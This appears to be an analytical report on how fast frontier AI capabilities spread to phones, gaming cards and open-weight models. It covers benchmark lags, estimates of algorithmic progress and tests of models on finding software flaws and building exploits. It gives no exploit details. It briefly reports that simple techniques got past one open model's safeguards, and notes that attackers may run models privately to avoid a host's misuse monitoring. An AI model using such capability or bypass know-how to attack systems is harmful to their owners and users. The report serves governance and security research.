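Epoch AI has since combined many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a more recent small model can be compared with earlier frontier models. The hosted version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 144.9 in February 2026, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 (142.0) and OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 (147.3). The frontier had therefore passed this level at least ten months earlier, though the scores are uncertain by several points in each direction. The model has 35 billion parameters, which take up about 19 GB at 4 bits, but it uses only 3 billion of them for each token, so it runs quickly. ModemGuides' *Best Open-Source LLMs of April 2026 + Hardware Needed* (2026), a buying guide, recommends the model's successor, which is the same size, for a Mac with 32 GB of memory or a 24 GB graphics card.

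Phones are further behind. A loose chain of comparisons suggests a lag of about two years. The Gemma 4 model with an effective 2.3 billion parameters roughly matches Gemma 3 27B. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Gemma 3 27B scored about as well as Claude 3 Opus, a frontier model from February 2024 (43% against 47% on GPQA Diamond, and 25 against 24 on Artificial Analysis's index).

| Hardware | Model | Earlier frontier model at a similar level | Lag |
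|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Gemma 4, 2.3 billion effective parameters (April 2026) | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | About 25 months |
| Laptop with 32 GB, or a gaming card | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (February 2026) | Slightly below o3 (April 2025) | About 10 months |
| RTX 5090 | EXAONE 4.0 32B (July 2025) | o1 (December 2024) | About 7 months |

The lags in the table come from different measures, so small differences between them mean little. Newer models for gaming cards have also come out, and by September 2026 reviewers were running Qwen3.8-27B on the RTX 5090 (Tom's Hardware, *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*). Kim compressed this model to 8.4 GB with little loss on long programming tasks, so the newest small models no longer need a top card.

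The best open model that ran on one GPU scored 40 on Artificial Analysis's index, 23 points below the top model, according to a chart from Mozilla's September 2026 report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If Mozilla's single GPU was a data-centre chip, which can have several times the memory of a gaming card, the gap for consumers was probably larger.

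### Open-weight models too large for home computers

The headline of that article, that open models are four months behind, refers to models of any size. Epoch AI also found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model released by then and looked up the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag is six months if the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than that of the model it catches up with. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

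*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and compared scores without allowing for uncertainty. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had come out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Open models therefore look closest to the frontier on release day, since the lag grows by a day every day until a better one comes out.

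The lag shows little sign of shrinking steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Mozilla, however, estimates that the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would soon overtake closed ones. That seems unlikely, and the trends are fitted to few models.

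Hardly anyone could run the best of these models at home. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware. Holding them would take the full memory of 49 RTX 5090 graphics cards. Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for serving the model. Quantization can't provide its usual saving, because Moonshot already publishes the model at about 4 bits per parameter. Even at 1.58 bits, it would need nearly 600 GB. Another model, Ergo, has 1.1 trillion parameters and would take up about 550 GB at 4 bits.

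Frontier performance therefore takes two to six months to reach organisations with a server or two, or anyone who rents one. It reaches gaming cards several months later.

### What a matching score leaves out

Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from August 2025, scores 61% on GPQA Diamond, as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in October 2024. On that test, a model small enough to run on a phone was less than ten months behind the frontier. But on MMLU-Pro, Hunyuan-4B scores only 52%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77%. Its closest match there is Claude 2.1 from November 2023, a lag of nearly two years.

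Developers know which tests people will use to judge their models, so they can train on similar questions, and the test questions themselves sometimes end up in the training text by accident. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, so it considers its four-month estimate likely to be too low. The estimate also leaves out models that the leading companies haven't released. Open models of any size lag further on less familiar tests. According to Epoch AI, they were about 7 months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture and 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities.

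Changing the tests can greatly change the measured gap between models. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 57 points and the American model Claude Fable 5, then the leader, 60. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by November, after the company had revised its index, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65. Better American models explain part of the change, but Chinese models also did worse on the tests added to the index, which include one of how often models make things up.

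That result fits Li's finding that newer models store no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. EXAONE may match o1 on science questions that mostly require reasoning while storing far fewer facts.

Another weakness of Epoch AI's gaming-card study is that it didn't test the compressed models. It assumed 4-bit weights when working out which models fit, but took their scores from existing evaluations. This hardly matters for short questions, but 4-bit compression does more harm on long inputs. Mozilla considers long inputs and complex agentic tasks weak points of open models in general.

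This evidence suggests that models that run on a gaming card are about a year behind the frontier in ordinary use, the same lag that LM Arena's users found. The lag is probably longer for long tasks. On obscure knowledge, these models may never catch up without a search tool.

### What could stop the trend

A tenfold fall in size every year can't last. After three more years, a model that now needs 30 billion parameters would need only 30 million. At 2 bits per parameter, those could store

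30 million × 2 bits = 60 million bits = 7.5 MB

of facts, which is less than one part in 200 of what Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. A test like MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, would become impossible at some point before that. Tests of pure reasoning might allow much smaller models, and nobody knows where the limit is.

Consumer hardware is improving more slowly than the models. NVIDIA's top gaming card went from 24 GB of memory in 2022 to 32 GB in 2025, an increase of a third, so nearly all the progress on gaming cards has to come from better models. Higher memory prices could also slow the spread to ordinary users, except those who already own a suitable machine. Phone and laptop makers buy memory from the same few manufacturers as data centres, and if data centres bid up the price, consumer devices will come with less memory or cost more.

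Longer answers are another obstacle. Epoch AI found that the average length of reasoning models' answers was growing fivefold a year. If that continued for two years, a 20,000-token answer would grow to 500,000 tokens. A 30-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token would need more than an hour to write it on an RTX 5090, even at the theoretical limit of 120 tokens a second. Mixture-of-experts models like Qwen3.5-35B-A3B would be much faster.

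The trend also depends on companies continuing to publish strong models. Many of the best come from China, and Tom's Hardware reports that tighter American rules on renting out chips and better defences against distillation could widen their lag of three to six months to about nine. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. It's unclear how much these companies rely on distillation. American security agencies alleged in September 2026 that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data extracted from Claude Fable 5, but Mozilla's report calls the claim unproven. If large open models fall further behind, small ones probably will too, because their developers often use the large ones as teachers.

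## How quickly the cost of training a given capability falls

People who run a strong model on a gaming card will depend on the company that trained it unless training also becomes cheap enough to do at home. Better methods and data keep lowering the amount of computation that training takes, a trend called algorithmic progress. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites widely varying estimates of this trend, in which the computation required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a capability that takes 1e25 FLOP to train this year would take between 3.3e24 and 1.7e23 FLOP next year.

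### The estimate of 3 times a year

Developers rarely retrain an old model to see how much cheaper it has become, so researchers have to compare different models instead. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 of them, using each model's date, its training compute and how well it predicted text. The method starts from a standard formula for the loss:

loss = E + A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ

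N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error from the part of the text that no model could predict. The other two terms are the extra error from limited model size and limited data. A, B, a and b are fitted constants.

To account for progress, the researchers replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so a later model behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it does. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. If both effective values grow 1.73-fold a year, a developer can reach the same loss a year later with about a third of the training compute, since 1.73 × 1.73 ≈ 3.

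In the fit, the required compute halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two similar figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the factor was about 4 a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3 from the prices of open models. The agreement is limited support for the fit, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running models, which needn't fall at the same rate as the cost of training them.

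### The estimate of 60 times a year

The figure of 60 comes from an analysis of test scores rather than loss. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on Artificial Analysis's index. For each level of the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), the analyst took the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had needed, and fitted a line through them whose slope is the yearly saving.

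At 50 points, the saving was about twofold a year, based on two models released five weeks apart. At 45 points, it was 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. The median across levels was 16-fold a year. The figure of 60 (57 before rounding) is an average across levels, weighted by the analyst's judgement. For the following year, the analyst expected a saving of about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true number lay between 2 and 200.

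In the discussion that followed, a critic suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training runs, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the high figures. The analyst recalculated without them, and the median stayed at 16 while the average fell to 44. The critic accepted the correction but still thought the method overestimated progress, because newer models are more likely to have trained on questions like those in the tests, and reasoning models score higher partly by writing longer answers, which takes compute that isn't counted as training compute. Even so, the critic's own prediction was far above 3. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8e24 FLOP to train, and the critic expected somebody to match its score a year later with about 3e23 FLOP, nearly 13 times less.

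People disagree partly because they are asking different questions. A leading company wants to know how much further better methods will take it with the compute it has. The spread of dangerous capabilities depends more on how fast the cost of reaching a given level falls once somebody has reached it. This catch-up progress is probably faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know the goal is attainable, can copy published methods, and can train on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch AI's study covered only pretraining, so it leaves out distillation and all the later training that raises test scores.

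Distillation also makes the high figures easy to misread, because a student's training compute excludes the far larger amount used to train its teacher. A rate of 16 or 60 therefore applies to a developer who can already use a stronger model. If that model is open-weight, the developer may have little reason to train another. For a developer who has to start from scratch, a figure closer to 3 is a better guide.

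### Savings that depend on the size of the training run

Under Epoch AI's formula, a better method reduces the compute needed for a small training run by the same factor as for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in a second 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work had estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If that gain applied at every scale, removing modern techniques from a small model should make it drastically less efficient.

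The researchers removed six techniques, including AdamW, a method for setting the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode each token's position in the text. Together, the techniques they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest of the 22,000-fold gain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, whose advantage grew with the amount of training compute. Progress for small models had therefore been much slower than the 22,000-fold figure implied.

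A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that the experiments omitted most of the techniques used in the best published models, and lists examples from DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. This is a reasonable objection about the current rate of progress. But several of these techniques refine mixture-of-experts designs, which help most in very large models, so they give little support to the idea that small runs share equally in the gains.

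Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, drew the same distinction for individual techniques. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent if it does little or even harm at small scale and a lot at large scale. Their measure is

compute-equivalent gain = compute with the old method ÷ compute with the new method

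for the same performance. A gain of 2 means that the new method needs half as much compute.

The team tested several techniques on small language models. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an account by one of the team (Josephson, 2025), gives the models' size as about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent techniques gave a combined gain of about 3.5. They were RoPE, layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range) and FlashAttention (which computes attention with less traffic to and from memory). The compute-dependent techniques made the smallest models worse, but matched the baseline as the models grew.

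Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. The experiments can't establish this because they were too small for such advances to help much. The estimate relies instead on other researchers' published results. The team also measured loss, so it could have missed differences in ability.

What counts as "large scale" also changes over time. Sanderson and colleagues class the transformer as compute-dependent and put its gain at 20 to 50 times, using translation results from 2017. In one comparison, a transformer trained with 3.3e18 FLOP did at least as well as the best earlier system, which had taken 7.7e19. An RTX 4090 can do that much computation in 11 hours, so the owner of a gaming card can now get at least much of the benefit of an advance that required serious hardware when it was new. Mixture-of-experts designs, by contrast, bring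 their greatest benefits in runs of more than 1e23 FLOP, according to Sanderson and colleagues, and the same card would take 38 years to perform 1e23 FLOP.

The benefit of an efficiency gain on cheap hardware therefore depends on how much of the gain remains in small training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 4 at 1e25 FLOP but only 1.1 at 1e20 FLOP, which one gaming card can do in two weeks. Someone training at home would hardly notice an improvement that a large developer would report as fourfold.

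Small developers may also have trouble finding such advances. Researchers can easily discard a technique that looks useless in a small experiment, so Josephson expects companies with a lot of compute to keep an advantage in research as well as in training. Tom Davidson has replied that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. That's true, but a leading company's "small" experiments can use hundreds of H100s.

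### Progress in runs that a gaming card could do

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured progress directly at a scale suited to cheap hardware. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. The largest runs used 1e19 FLOP, which takes about 33 hours on an RTX 4090.

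At that size, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the whole period, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains hardly affected each other, so we can multiply them:

12 × 3.7 ≈ 44 times in six years, or about 1.9 times a year

This rate of decline in training cost is slower than the lowest usual estimate. It covers only pretraining with public methods, so including distillation and later training stages would make the decline faster.

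The large share of the gain that comes from better data helps people with little hardware. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Its 2025 counterpart drew on the whole web, and its makers trained a separate model to pick out the text that improves performance most. Small models benefit a lot from this selection because they have little capacity to spare for low-quality text, while Patel and Han suspect that large ones can absorb almost everything. The dataset's makers have already done the filtering, and anyone can download the result.

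Small runs can also improve faster when many people work on them. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on the same hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. If that took two years, the speed-up was nearly sixfold a year. It would be a mistake to expect the same rate for useful abilities, because the contestants tune everything to one model and one target, and they can save time by using the chips more fully as well as by reducing the arithmetic.

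### The steeper fall in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave outsiders a rare look at pretraining progress inside a leading company. It reported the log-perplexity, or loss, of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code held out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8. With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and about 2.2 or less for the newest models.

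*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to pretraining loss figures. In this fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The graph plots loss against date, not compute. Loss falls when a company spends more as well as when its methods improve, so the graph doesn't establish that training is getting cheaper seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to AI doing part of the work.

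In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) suggests a more specific explanation. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, and once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power that was already available. The published figures fit this explanation rather well. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and the later o3 had 0.902, so the loss had hardly moved since GPT-4. Catching up after such a long pause would look like a sudden acceleration.

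The measurements are also in doubt. The newsletter writer thezvi mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. That could distort the earlier, flatter part of the curve but wouldn't explain a steep fall among the 2026 models.

Loss also doesn't capture a large part of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply, Anthropic's chief scientist Kaplan (2026) points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. IT之家 reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Methods that track only loss, including the one behind the estimate of 3 times a year, can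 therefore understate how fast the cost of a given capability falls.

We can't tell from any of this how much more efficient small training runs became in 2026. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train models of the same small size with its old and new methods and publish the difference. If the new methods work at any scale, they could help owners of gaming cards once somebody publishes or rediscovers them. If they work only in huge runs, the steep part of the curve doesn't apply to cheap hardware. Kaplan did disclose that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, some of them much less. One gaming card would need 38,000 years to do 1e26 FLOP.

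### From 1e25 FLOP to one gaming card

Barnett gives an example of the point at which compute-based governance would probably become infeasible, which is when a single consumer GPU is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. An RTX 4090 that runs for a year at full speed delivers

8.3e13 FLOP/s × 3.15e7 seconds ≈ 2.6e21 FLOP

Take a capability that costs 1e25 FLOP today, about half the training compute of GPT-4. That is 3,800 times too much for the card. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the wait is

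years = log(3,800) ÷ log(r)

| Yearly fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Years until one card is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Patel and Han, small runs with public methods | 13 |
| 3 times | Epoch AI, loss across 231 models | 7.5 |
| 16 times | Median of the catch-up analysis | 3 |
| 60 times | Weighted average of the catch-up analysis | 2 |

These numbers show how much depends on the rate, but they are not forecasts, because they assume that the compute required keeps falling at the same speed across nearly four orders of magnitude. The catch-up analysis includes no fall that large. Its longest series covers less than two and a half years at the very bottom of the index, and the fitted line drops by a factor of about 800. As the training run shrinks from 1e25 FLOP towards 2.6e21, it also loses the benefit of every technique that works only at large scale, so a rate measured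 on large clusters overstates how quickly the requirement falls in the last part of that range.

No card runs at full speed for a year. At 40% of full speed, the figure assumed for the Llama 3 cluster, a card would deliver only 1e21 FLOP in that time. This adds only ten months to the wait if the compute needed falls 3-fold each year, and less than three months if it falls 60-fold. Using ten cards instead of one shortens the wait by about two years at the slower rate, if they can work together efficiently.

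Memory is a harder limit, because training for longer doesn't get around it. Training takes about 10 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 24 GB card can hold at most about 2.4 billion parameters, and fewer once it also stores intermediate results. Llama 3 70B, which took 6.3e24 FLOP to train, has almost 30 times as many. Keeping some of this data in the computer's main memory makes room for a larger model but slows training.

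Suppose the capability does fit into 2.4 billion parameters. In a year, the card could train such a model on

2.6e21 ÷ (6 × 2.4 billion) ≈ 180 billion tokens

Liquid AI used 22 trillion tokens to train LFM3, a smaller model than the one considered here. Someone would have to find a way to teach the larger model an ability that now takes 1e25 FLOP of training, using less than a hundredth of the text that LFM3 needed for much more modest results.

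## Tests of small and open models on dangerous tasks

Training a dangerous model on a gaming card is still far off, so anyone who wants to run one at home has to download it. Researchers have tested many of the available models on hacking, fraud and persuasion, and the results depend heavily on the task. Some models with 7 billion parameters write political messages as persuasive as those of many larger models. In simulated attacks on a company network, even open-weight models far too big for a gaming card get only partway through.

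### Eight cheaper models and two old flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Within days the security firm AISLE argued that much of the work of finding such flaws didn't need such a powerful model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, reports giving eight cheaper models the code around two of the flaws Mythos had found.

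All eight models identified a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system that runs mainly on servers. The flaw lets an attacker take complete control of a machine, but it is a common type of programming error. A 27-year-old flaw in a related system, OpenBSD, takes careful mathematical reasoning to spot, and only GPT-OSS-120b worked it out in full. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, concluded that the OpenBSD code was secure.

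Some of the "cheaper" models were not small. The table lists the five models whose size Fort gives, with the memory their parameters would take up at 4 bits each.

| Model | Parameters | Size at 4 bits | Grade on OpenBSD flaw | False alarms on fixed FreeBSD code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 20 billion | 10 GB | C | 3 of 3 runs |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 16 GB | B+ | 1 of 1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | F | 1 of 3 |
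| GPT-OSS-120b | 120 billion | 60 GB | A+ | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | B− | 3 of 3 |

Fort stresses that GPT-OSS-120b has only 5.1 billion active parameters, but that number understates how much memory the model needs. It is a mixture of experts, and all 120 billion parameters have to be in memory for it to run quickly. They would nearly fill two RTX 5090s. The three models in the table that fit on one gaming card all found the FreeBSD flaw, but none of them fully explained the OpenBSD one.

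AISLE also gave the models a lot of help: the faulty function, some background on how the program used it, and, in the OpenBSD case, a hint about which calculation to check. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission), objects to how much these prompts revealed. Fort accepts that the scores are an upper limit on what the models would manage in a fully autonomous search.

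A reader then gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE repeated this check with six models, three times each. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also reported one in 12 of 18 runs on the fixed code, which a commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* called "terrible specificity". If one function in 1,000 were faulty, a model with those error rates would raise 667 alarms per 1,000 functions, 666 of them false. The false alarm rate on ordinary code may be lower, since a repaired function looks much like a faulty one. Still, finding the flaw in the faulty code is weak evidence of skill if a model reports flaws in nearly all the code it is given.

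Fort also tested more than 25 models on a short program that looks unsafe but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b got it right, while several much larger closed models got it wrong. Fort describes this as close to inverse scaling, where smaller models do better than larger ones. One short program is weak evidence for that, particularly as GPT-OSS-120b and Gemma 4 31B also got it wrong.

AISLE sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that the system around a model matters more than the model. According to the penetration tester's essay, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who cited AISLE's test when calling Mythos marketing hype, is an adviser to the firm. However, AISLE published its full transcripts and added the embarrassing results on fixed code to its own article.

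### Searching a whole file

A real search starts with a large amount of code and no hints. Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning tools, ran a test closer to this, reported in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and simply asked them to find the vulnerability, eight times per model. Three were leading closed models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and the others were DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus.

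None of the models fully identified either flaw. GPT-5.4 came closest on FreeBSD, naming the right function and part of the problem in two of eight attempts. On OpenBSD, Qwen named the right function every time, but only once as its main finding. Narrowing the search to a single function greatly improved the results. All three closed models then recognised the FreeBSD flaw, and Opus 4.6 fully explained the OpenBSD flaw once in eight attempts.

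Semgrep's result is evidence of how much AISLE's hints helped. It is not evidence that small models are too small for this work, because the leading closed models also failed on whole files. AISLE's follow-up suggests that better software around a model can replace some of the hints. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that asks a model to write a briefing on each file, look for flaws, and then review each finding several times while searching the rest of the code.

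With the scanner, GPT-OSS-20b found the FreeBSD flaw in a 1,653-line file in two of three runs. GPT-OSS-120b found it in all three, and Qwen3 32B in one. Together, six models wrongly reported that flaw in only one of 18 runs on the fixed file. So a 20-billion-parameter model with a good set-up seems to have done better than Opus 4.6 with a plain request, although the two companies scored answers differently.

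The scanner has limits. AISLE wrote the scanner's prompts for the broad class of errors that includes the FreeBSD flaw, and Fort doesn't report finding the OpenBSD flaw with it. When AISLE tried the scanner on flaws it had already discovered in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, the scanner reliably found only a handful, and there were some that no model found.

AISLE also ran the scanner on about 35,000 files at the core of FreeBSD, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest closed model. The whole follow-up cost less than $100 in model fees. The team still had to do an important part of the job, using coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 most promising of the hundreds of findings that passed the automatic review. Several were real errors, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one.

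An outside test with smaller models had the same difficulty. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 files with GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 4 31B, both of which fit on a gaming graphics card. At first the models seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw. A rerun found it, but among many false alarms.

Larger models seem to find more flaws in complicated software. The penetration tester's essay reports that Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 and credited 271 of them to Mythos. In cURL, a much smaller and very thoroughly checked program, Mythos found one minor flaw. Open models can be strong at a narrow task. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, an open-weight model beat Mythos at finding one class of flaw in web applications, at $4.29 a run. The comparison is rough because Semgrep graded Mythos by a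 different method and ran it in a product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

The penetration tester compares finding a flaw to noticing a weakness in a padlock, and an exploit to the pick that opens it. AISLE asked its models to describe how an exploit might work, but not to build and test one. None of them thought of the step that had made Mythos's FreeBSD exploit work. Several suggested other ways around the problem, which AISLE didn't test. Fort writes that the experiments don't show open models finding and exploiting the flaw by themselves, and suggests that Mythos's advantage may lie in inventing this kind of step.

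At first, the models differed more in their ability to build exploits. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. According to the essay, Mythos reached the most severe level on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 reached it on one or two, though GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on many other cyber tests.

In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Kumari (2026) reports Anthropic's tests of the model in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks, while its predecessor GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded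 on none.

In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in most of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and objects to the way it released GLM-5.3, but Epoch AI published independent evidence of the model's skill a month later. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. This is easier than starting from nothing, because a published fix reveals a lot about the flaw.

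Anthropic also gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws. The model combined them into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in fees.

Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a working exploit is only one of many steps in a major cyberattack, and that several things have to go right before it does harm. A few weeks earlier, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert had seen little public evidence of much change. By the end of October, after a surge of newly disclosed flaws and reported break-ins, Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous about it. Those incidents are hard to attribute to open models, since attackers could also have used closed models or none.

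### How far open models trail on cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber skills of leading models since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

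One part of the evaluation used 70 separate tasks, such as finding flaws or breaking weak cryptography. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security knowledge, and eight called for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

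The other part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI built simulated networks, one of which has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier of cyber capability.

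AISI treats the longer lag on whole attacks as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked security skills or because they couldn't sustain a long task. The simulated networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the open models to perform their best, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

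Other measurements mostly agree. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release but well below the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a 291-task study by Lyptus Research that found open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. That is about twice the lag Raschka found for the best open model on general benchmarks.

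AISI had warned in July that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open models would repeat the jump in skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. About four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 came close to it on ExploitBench. Open models can therefore lag less on a particular skill than on a broad index, and that skill may be the one an attacker lacks.

### The hardware behind those results

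None of these lags is for a model that fits on a gaming PC. DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up 800 GB at 4 bits, which would fill 25 top gaming cards or ten H100s with 80 GB each. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions released weights for a model with 320 billion parameters. At 4 bits, those weights need 160 GB, which would fill five top gaming cards and leave no room for the cache. If that model is GLM-5.3-Flash, GLM-5.3 itself needs more.

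Renting access to such a model is cheap. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attack run costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both solved every time, Opus cost about 45 times as much per task ($12.50 versus $0.28). An attacker might still prefer to run the model on a private machine, because a company that hosts a model can watch for misuse and close the account.

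Even a model that fits on a home graphics card may be too slow. A 30-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090 can write at most 67 tokens a second, and at that speed 100 million tokens would take 17 days. The real time would be shorter, because the model only has to read some of those tokens, and the card processes those faster. Using fewer tokens saves time but makes the model less capable. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens, and tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours when it had ten million.

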